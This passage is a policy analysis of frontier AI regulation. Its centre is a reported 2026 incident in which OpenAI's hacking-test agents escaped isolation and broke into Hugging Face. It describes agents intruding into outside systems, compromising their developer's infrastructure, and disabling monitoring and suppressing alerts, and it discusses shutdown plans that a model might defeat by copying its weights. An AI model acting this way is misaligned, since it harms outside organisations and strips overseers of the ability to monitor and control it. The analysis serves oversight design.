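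The study's last concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. Much of this would happen inside a company before it released anything. The Act's transparency reports would come too late to warn anyone, since a company must issue them only when it makes a model available to others. The state would have to rely on the confidential summaries of internal risk that companies send it, by default, every three months. A developer could train and use a more capable successor between two summaries, and officials would learn of it only if the company had assessed the risk and included that assessment in the next summary.

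## The Hugging Face incident and what regulators could see

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had signed the European code a year earlier, and for six months SB 53 had required it to follow its own safety framework. Even so, Hugging Face told the FBI about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

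### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It told the public the next day, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

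OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began, and the announcement came one day later. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, whereas regulators usually worry that a developer knows more than they do.

One reason may be the volume of testing. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

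It is less clear when California's officials found out. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Politico report. His statement includes neither a date nor the source of his office's information. Bonta had a connection to OpenAI that most of his colleagues lacked, because he had signed a binding agreement with the company when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety.

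The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI on 3 August relied on press reports and what the two companies had published. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely.

Other incidents took longer to surface. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press coverage of the hack dated 23 September, about three months later. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed such breakouts weeks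 or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry. Myrow describes that investigation as a response to the Hugging Face attack, though Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. California sued OpenAI four days later.

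### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Politico reported that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which it defines four kinds.

Two of them require a death or bodily injury: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including changing or stealing them, and loss of control of a frontier model. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported that the attack killed or injured anyone.

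The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. The attack was the right type of event, because the agents acted without meaningful human oversight, but the harm fell far short of the Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not apply in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI could argue that it was running a hacking test and that getting past controls is not the same as deception. A regulator could reply that the test was designed to test attacks on practice targets, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. No court has decided which reading is right.

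A later finding may fit this fourth category better. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

The definition excludes many incidents that fall between a harmless test and a disaster. An agent could break into a hundred companies and copy their customers' data, and the incident would not be reportable if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the agent did not deceive its developer. Regulators would learn least about small failures, even though these could show them that a developer's controls were weak before anything worse happened.

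### Which stages of development the rules cover

Officials also need information before anything goes wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules, as of January 2026, treat AI systems that a company uses only internally. The table shows what the study implies for each stage.

| Rules | Training and testing | Internal use | Release | After an incident |
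|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | Risk assessment continues, but for models never placed on the market the AI Office mainly sees a general framework | Detailed Model Report | Reports of serious incidents at any stage |
| California's SB 53 | Framework only, unless testing counts as internal use | Framework must cover it; confidential risk summaries, by default quarterly | Public transparency report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
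| New York's RAISE Act | Developer must register before developing a frontier model in the state | Same as California | Same as California | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European rules reach furthest into development. Kwon and Casper think they also cover most internal use, because a developer that builds a model into a system for its own use counts as having placed the model on the market, but nobody has tested that reading. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had five days under the code to report it to the AI Office. It announced the attack publicly within that time, but that is not the same as reporting it to the Office.

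The two state laws require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. Companies also decide which changes to a model are big enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, even though the company classed each change as too small to disclose. The next quarterly summary might mention the improvement, but the state would not receive the test data behind it.

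A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first need to know that the developer had a system worth examining. The bill would also ban developers that break its rules from deploying their systems. That ban applies only when a system leaves the company, so it could not stop a company from using a dangerous system internally.

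The Hugging Face attack happened at an even earlier stage than internal deployment, which is the stage Kwon and Casper worry about. They distinguish internal deployment, in which a system does useful work for its developer, from development. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, so a strict reader could place them outside the rules on internal use as well. One of the two models involved had not been released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so no transparency report was due for it yet.

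Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders get no signals about internal systems like those that users and researchers provide after a release. The attack is a partial exception, because when a model breaks into another company, that company can notice. But California also alleges that OpenAI's agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. An incident like that has no outside victim, so regulators depend on the company or its employees to tell them.

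### What OpenAI changed, and what moved it

TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI restricted access to the research model involved. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Research and customer products continued.

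The company also promised stronger controls on agents, "more isolated" test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. It reviewed its models' past activity more widely and notified affected organisations. It published a technical report, and METR and Redwood published independent ones in August. On 16 September it issued a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

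The pauses, the reports and the disclosure framework are public. The improvements to isolation and monitoring are harder to confirm because the descriptions come from OpenAI. OpenAI's reasons for acting are even harder to establish, and the order of events is only limited evidence of them.

SB 53's reporting duty probably did not cause OpenAI's pause, since it reportedly did not apply. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August and sent its first information requests later that month, after OpenAI had announced the pause. OpenAI may have paused partly because it expected the Commission to act, but no public document shows this.

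The attorneys general wrote two weeks before OpenAI announced the pause, so their letter could have contributed. But they had asked OpenAI to stop certain hacking tests, and the company paused a different activity, which makes the letter a weaker explanation. The disclosure framework came shortly after Bonta announced his investigation. By then OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and from researchers who were finding incidents on their own. Customers may have asked for reassurance too, but OpenAI does not mention them in its public statements.

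Staff were already pressing OpenAI before the attack. Its researchers considered better monitoring important, but the company went without it. The attack gave these researchers a real case to point to, which probably strengthened their position. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and the simplest explanation is that its managers saw their safeguards fail and decided to improve them. This is an inference, but it fits the timing better than any legal demand does.

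Legal pressure has a better-documented effect on what regulators learn. The investigation led OpenAI to tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The state still received only limited information about the incidents.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

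On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. According to The Next Web, OpenAI is the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

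The proposal addresses two weaknesses that the attack exposed. The definition sets no minimum for injuries or damage, so it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A duty to monitor would also help companies notice attacks sooner. OpenAI had nothing to report for nine days because it had not noticed this one. Without that duty, an incident-reporting rule depends on whatever monitoring the company chooses to do.

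There are good reasons to think the request was sincere. OpenAI asked for a rule that would have applied to its own worst incident, and it had already backed laws in New York and Illinois with stronger requirements than California's. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the specific proposal. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, so it helps when OpenAI says so.

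The request also served OpenAI's interests. The company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, and Calvin found its later account of that support "a little funny". OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard, which would spare it from following many different state laws. It calls this strategy "reverse federalism". Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

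The timing also meant that OpenAI risked little by making the request. California's legislative session was in its last days, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if the legislature did nothing.

The two readings are compatible. A developer that has decided to pay for better monitoring would like its rivals to pay for it too, and a law is the most reliable way to make them. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit something similar about slowing down, which only the leading companies were in a position to do voluntarily. The proposal could therefore benefit both OpenAI and the public, but legislators still need to examine its limits. Its definition of an incident covers attacks on outsiders, so if agents took over OpenAI's own systems, the company might not have to report it to the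 state, though the separate security requirement might apply.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta filed the state's case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

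The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

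The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. OpenAI can answer that only a limited number of organisations have suffered an intrusion so far, so the state needs to persuade the court that the risk to everyone else is serious enough to count.

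Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure counts the times OpenAI said it had lost control of agents, and IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some could have been minor, but outsiders cannot tell without a description of each one.

The state accuses OpenAI of withholding those descriptions. It says the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, denied that the company had stonewalled. He told Myrow that OpenAI had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

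The problem does extend beyond OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their models, and the advocacy groups' lawsuit names five developers. But Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, so he may yet sue others. Similar failures at competitors also do not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests.

SB 53 is not one of the two statutes named in the caption of the state's complaint, and the introduction does not mention it. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful practices. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. To show a violation of SB 53, it would also have to show that those policies were in the framework that binds OpenAI under the Act. This could be harder because OpenAI keeps that framework separate from its voluntary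 policy. A claim about misleading statements would not require this, because it can rest on anything OpenAI told the public.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has named two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the maximum total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted each person whom OpenAI had misled, a hypothetical one million misled customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

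The other remedies could affect OpenAI's safety work more directly. The state wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court to order the company to make its testing safe. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. The state would then be prescribing measures through a court, after legislators had for years left the choice of measures to developers. Ho also expects that discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

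### Does suing on disclosed incidents discourage candour?

The state based its case partly on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to disclose less, though no evidence yet shows that they have.

Suppose a company discovers an incident that no outsider has noticed. If it counts only costs, it discloses the incident when

*D* ≤ *q* × *H*,

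where *D* is the cost of disclosing, *q* is the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and *H* is the cost if it does. With invented figures of $20 million for *D* and $100 million for *H*, the company discloses if *q* is at least 20 per cent. If lawsuits double the cost of disclosure to $40 million, *q* has to reach 40 per cent.

A lawsuit can also make hiding more expensive. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling as well as of poor safeguards, and *H* would rise if courts punished concealment heavily. If it reached $200 million, the company would again disclose whenever *q* was at least 20 per cent. The effect on candour depends on whether a company that reports promptly ends up better off than one that conceals. A state could make the advantage of reporting clearer by promising lower penalties for early and complete reports.

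The attack on Hugging Face was likely to be discovered, because Hugging Face had noticed it and gone to the FBI. Discovery is much less likely when agents disable monitoring inside a company and affect nobody else. Lawsuits are therefore most likely to discourage companies from disclosing internal failures, which regulators already know the least about. Protecting employees who report these failures would help, but SB 53's special protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

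A company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it, as Coglianese and Lazer's planning model predicts. OpenAI could report more than 80 losses of control only because it had searched for them. A rival with poorer logs might honestly report five and look safer. If officials treat the number of reported incidents as a measure of danger, companies will have a reason to monitor less. The duty to monitor that OpenAI proposed would weaken that incentive if someone outside each company could check whether it was monitoring properly.

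## Independent auditors and state-set baseline standards

An auditor who can read a company's logs and question its engineers can learn much more than a regulator who receives only the company's reports. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and California passed two laws on who may do this kind of work. In November, experts advising Governor Newsom recommended that California also set minimum safety standards and license auditors to check whether developers meet them.

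### What an auditor can learn

A report that a model failed a hacking test may rest on a single careless attempt. An auditor can count the attempts in the logs, ask the engineers why they stopped, and run the test again. An auditor who has worked for several developers will also notice when one company's test environment is weaker than the others'.

This helps most with hidden conduct, such as a skipped test. To find hidden risks, the auditor also has to test the model for abilities that the company never looked for.

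An audit helps the regulator only if the auditor reports its findings and the report reaches the regulator. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, limit what it examines, or replace one that was too critical. Even an auditor that charges nothing needs the company's cooperation. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

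Suppose an auditor finds a serious flaw and is tempted to leave it out. If it considers only money, it reports the flaw when

*k* × *R* ≤ *s* × *L*,

where *k* is the chance that the client leaves after a bad report, *R* is what the client is worth to the auditor, *s* is the chance that someone discovers the omission, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose. With invented figures, let the client be worth $10 million and let *k* be 50 per cent, so that honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average. An auditor with ten such clients, all of whom would leave after a scandal, has $100 million at stake and will report the flaw if *s* is at least 5 per cent. An auditor with only two clients has $20 million at stake, and *s* has to reach 25 per cent.

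Specialist AI auditors will resemble the second case, because there are few frontier developers. A big accountancy firm has far more to lose from a scandal but probably knows less about how a hacking test can go wrong.

### Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's SB 53 and adds a yearly audit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as the three states that have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026). These developers must hire a third party to do the audit and give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs.

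The Illinois auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report must describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

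California came close to imposing such a duty in 2025. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol, with the results going to the Attorney General. The legislature removed this requirement, and the Assembly committee found that audit requirements had also been removed from several other California AI bills. Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked common procedures or rules of conduct.

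The two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 mostly address that objection. AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits whether a company's internal controls meet state law. According to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these auditors must register with the state, keep their evidence for ten years, and decline audits that would involve judging their own work. Nobody may audit a former employer within 12 months of leaving if they had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while the audit is under way, but the final law dropped an earlier version's ban on taking one for 12 months afterward. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer after the audit may therefore still be reluctant to offend it.

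SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Applicants must explain which tests and methods they will use, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state can suspend an organization for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. But developers don't have to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary.

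| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Risks that a system or model poses |
| Standard | The Act and the developer's own framework | State law, with industry auditing standards where they exist | Methods that the verifier proposes when it applies |
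| Who chooses and pays | The developer | Normally the client | Normally the client, at market rates that cannot depend on the result |
| Who sees the findings | State officials can see the report; the public gets a summary | The client | No rule on findings; verifiers report their methods to the state each year |

The last row shows the biggest difference. An Illinois official can read the whole audit report. In California, a registered auditor could find that a developer had ignored its framework and report this only to the developer, because AB 1405 does not require the auditor to tell the state. The report must list anything the auditor couldn't examine, which would be useful evidence if the Attorney General later obtained the report.

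Newsom ordered officials to move faster than the two laws required. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, brings the criteria for verifiers forward from January 2028 to May 2027, and the register of auditors from January 2029 to December 2027. AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

### Following a framework and having a good one

An audit can confirm that a company kept its promises even if those promises weren't worth much. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test 50 times before release, and an auditor correctly confirms from the logs that it did. If the practice targets were far easier to hack than real networks, the test still didn't reveal much about how dangerous the model is.

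An auditor needs access, patience and some technical understanding to check whether a company complied with its framework. To judge whether the framework is adequate, the auditor has to know how capable the model is, what an attacker could do with it and how much risk is acceptable, and that last question is partly political. A company also has better grounds to dispute a judgment about adequacy. A log showing 12 attempts is hard to dispute if the company promised 50, but experts can honestly disagree about whether 50 are enough.

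The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. It should catch cases where engineers never installed a promised safeguard, which an outside group cannot detect by comparing published documents. It would be less useful for resolving a case like the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the framework required. An auditor would have had to choose between the two readings with OpenAI as its client. Companies also have the same reason to write vague frameworks as they do under SB 53.

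SB 813 comes closer to judging adequacy, because its verifiers assess the risks themselves, but it covers only companies that volunteer. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft released in June 2026, would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year to check both their compliance and the adequacy of their frameworks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Officials would receive the results and could refer a case to the US Attorney General. The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, went before the House in July.

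### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed private verifiers comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who developed it with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark under the name "regulatory markets". Under their proposal, private regulators would write the detailed rules as well as apply them, whereas an ordinary auditor only applies rules written by someone else.

The government sets an outcome, for example that models under test must not reach outside systems. Private organizations then apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it. One might require a particular network design, while another might allow any design but have its own staff attack it every week. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed organization of its choice, which inspects the developer and makes it fix problems. The government supervises the licensed organizations and withdraws the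 licence of any that fail to deliver the outcome.

The proposal is meant to spare officials from having to know the best way to isolate a test, and to let a private regulator change its rules as soon as the technology changes, without waiting for the legislature. Competition should also reward organizations that find cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety. Dean Ball, whose paper with Ramakrishnan counted the frontier developers, has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision.

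AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the developer would typically choose and pay the organization that certifies it. Competition may then favour speed over thoroughness. If two licensed organizations charge the same, but one needs four weeks for its tests and the other four days, a developer racing to release a model will prefer the faster one, and the slower one must cut back its tests or lose business.

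Supporters can reply that the government sets the outcome and can withdraw the licence, so private regulators also take a risk by being lenient. This works if officials can measure the outcome. They could count confirmed escapes from test environments and compare the clients of different private regulators, although a regulator with better logs would look worse because it would catch more of them. For catastrophic weapons risks they have nothing to count, since every private regulator will show a perfect record until a disaster happens. Officials would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

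An early version of SB 813 would have protected certified developers from liability for harm. Under the version that became law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome. Connecticut has adopted a similar rule for a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Because a certificate can help a company in court without protecting it completely, the company still has a financial reason to care whether the assessment was right.

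### Insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance for developers instead of certification. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a danger, so it has a reason to test the model carefully, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse cover if a developer won't fix them. It may hire the same experts a developer would, but they would be working for a client that wants an accurate answer.

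This improves the incentive only for losses that the insurer must pay. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and the insurer puts the chance of a major disaster at 1 per cent a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk saves it $5 million a year, so it can offer the developer a discount of up to that amount. If the disaster would cause $50 billion of harm, the same precaution is worth $250 million a year to the public. The insurer would not insist on a precaution costing $100 million, although the public would gain from it.

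Insurers also usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI-assisted pandemic, so they have to estimate the risk from the same uncertain tests as everyone else. A legislature could raise the required cover, but insurers may be unwilling to sell a policy large enough to bankrupt them. Insurance looks more promising for smaller and more frequent harms, such as break-ins at other companies, where a victim can make a claim and an insurer can afford the losses. It does little about an agent that disables its developer's monitoring but harms nobody outside the company.

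### Changing who picks the auditor

A less radical solution is to keep auditors but stop clients from choosing them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tried this in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly assigned auditors to plants, paid the auditors from a central fund, and used back-checks, in which someone else repeats a measurement to see whether the auditor reported it correctly.

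Random assignment and central payment reduce *k* × *R* in the formula above, because a plant that dislikes its auditor's report can't switch to another auditor. Back-checks raise *s*, the chance that someone discovers a false report. The changes reinforce each other, because an auditor with a secure fee may still invent a reading to save effort if nobody checks it, and back-checks alone may not stop an auditor from shading a doubtful reading in favour of a client it wants to keep.

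The first two changes would be fairly easy to copy in AI. A state could collect a fee from each developer, put the money in a common fund and send evaluators from an approved list. Random assignment is harder because only a few organizations are qualified, and some of them will have worked for the developer or helped write its tests. Officials might have to choose among two or three candidates, but the developer still wouldn't choose its own evaluator.

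Back-checks are the difficult part because AI has no agreed quantity of danger to measure. Pollution is a physical quantity, so two inspectors with good instruments who sample the same chimney at the same time should get similar readings. If one team gets an AI model to complete 12 of 50 hacking tasks and another gets it to complete 21, the first team may have been careless, or the second may have written better instructions. An official who punished the first team for its lower score might therefore be punishing an honest disagreement.

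A second auditor can properly back-check some parts of an AI audit, such as whether the first auditor counted the test runs correctly, whether a machine in the test environment could reach the internet, and whether an alarm sounded when an agent switched off its monitoring. The second auditor can also rerun a test with the same model, tools and instructions, which would expose a fabricated result but not a test that was too easy. Random assignment and repeated measurement should therefore improve audits of compliance more than judgements about whether a framework is adequate.

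### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has proposed a kind of independent review that gives evaluators more freedom than California's law does. Under its June 2026 legislative framework, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models. The evaluator would then publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. It could not reveal confidential details such as a model's design, but it could criticise the developer's behaviour during the review. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any single developer.

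In September Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period. This could make up for an important weakness of yearly audits, which can miss a model that the company trains, uses internally and replaces between visits. An evaluator who is there every week can also see how managers react to an awkward test result before anyone writes the official account.

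Evaluators who share an office with engineers for years may come to see problems as the engineers do, and a company that invited them can ask them to leave. To judge how much the two promises are worth, outsiders would need to know terms such as who selects the evaluators, which systems they can access, and what they may publish without permission.

The state took up the idea within a week. In his order of 18 September, Newsom asked officials to study whether California could require every large frontier developer to embed designated verifiers, who would periodically audit it on site. He also asked about independent checks of the companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and about a verified "kill switch" for frontier models. A legal duty would make it much harder for a company to end the arrangement after a critical finding.

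### What California's experts recommended

The state published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. The role the report gives to licensed verifiers clearly shows Hadfield's influence, but the report departs from a pure regulatory market because the state would set the minimum standards.

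The standards would apply throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement refers to "all AI companies", while other accounts describe duties for large frontier developers. Verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, assess the developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. AB 1405 and SB 813 don't guarantee that the state would receive full audit results.

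The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or technical competence. According to CalMatters, the experts also want the state to consider letting officials assign evaluations, so that AI companies no longer hire their own auditors. This recommendation is the closest to the Gujarat design. The other proposals would work less well without assigned evaluations, because a verifier with broad access and a duty to report everything still has reason to look less closely if the developer can replace it.

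According to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, companies would have to prove that they met the standards, and a court could make that proof a condition of developing further models. Halting development for even a few weeks could cost a company far more in lost sales than SB 53's maximum penalty. Poor records, which make a company harder to penalize under SB 53, would instead make it harder for the company to show that it had complied.

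For emergencies, each company would need a tested plan for shutting down its models. Verifiers would look for ways the plan could fail, such as the model copying its weights elsewhere or an outsider getting hold of the controls. The state could order a shutdown if there was compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the company did not act. The order would take effect at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order once the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

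The shutdown power is useful only if somebody notices the emergency in time, which OpenAI did not do during the attack on Hugging Face. The monitoring standards may therefore matter more. Companies would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and the normal reporting deadline would shrink from 15 days to 48 hours. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

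The most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it considered the risk unacceptable.

A cap on the share would not limit the total. If the company doubled its chips to 200,000, it could double its automated research without breaking the rule. Better software would also let the same number of chips do more. Wiblin points out that companies could also relabel research as something else unless the law defined it carefully. An AI system that fixes errors in training software is arguably doing both routine maintenance and AI research. The quarterly figures may be worth having even without a cap, because officials could use them to see how fast automation was growing and ask about sudden changes.

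### Are minimum standards premature?

The best evidence for minimum standards is the frameworks companies wrote when they were free to choose the contents. Some lacked capability thresholds or conditions for stopping, and several companies later loosened the figures that made their promises checkable. An audit of whether a company follows its own framework would not have corrected any of this. With a state standard, the auditor can also check the framework against a required minimum, and a developer can't improve its result by promising less. Competition also does less damage if rivals must meet the same minimum.

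The main argument against acting now is that an early rule could entrench an ineffective policy, a risk that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also raise. SB 53 had been in force for less than 11 months when the recommendations appeared, so there had been little time for it to produce the evidence legislators wanted. But the incidents of 2026 provided considerable evidence that some companies did not isolate or monitor their tests properly, and California hardly needs several more years of reports to establish that.

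Business groups also doubt that a state can write good standards. The July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could match established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. TechNet warned that companies might face incompatible "best practices" in different states. Legislators dropped the commission from the final law and told the agency to convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

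The Chamber's argument was strongest against a commission that would cover AI in hospitals, transport and finance as well as frontier models. Writing standards for a handful of similar developers is a smaller job, and the November report would refer to national and international standards instead of starting from nothing. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported the July bill, argued that a permanent body can revise standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute. That is probably true, but revising them every few months would make it harder for companies to plan and for auditors to compare one year with the next.

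A minimum standard could also displace better work. Suppose a developer isolates its tests with an unusual design that works well. The state then adopts a standard based on a more common design, and verifiers write their procedures for the common one. The developer has to rebuild its system or spend months proving that the existing one is equivalent to the standard, and the engineers who do this have less time to improve the isolation.

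Regulators can reduce this drawback by letting a company use another method if it achieves the same objective, as the European code does for its security measures. They can also focus standards on precautions that are unlikely to become harmful as models improve and that a second auditor can check, such as keeping logs that an agent can't delete, testing whether alarms work, and blocking unapproved connections from a test environment. It is much harder to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, or the number of test runs needed to establish that a model has reached it. A detailed standard on those points could soon be out of date, so there is more reason to leave them to each company's framework and have verifiers judge the company's reasoning.

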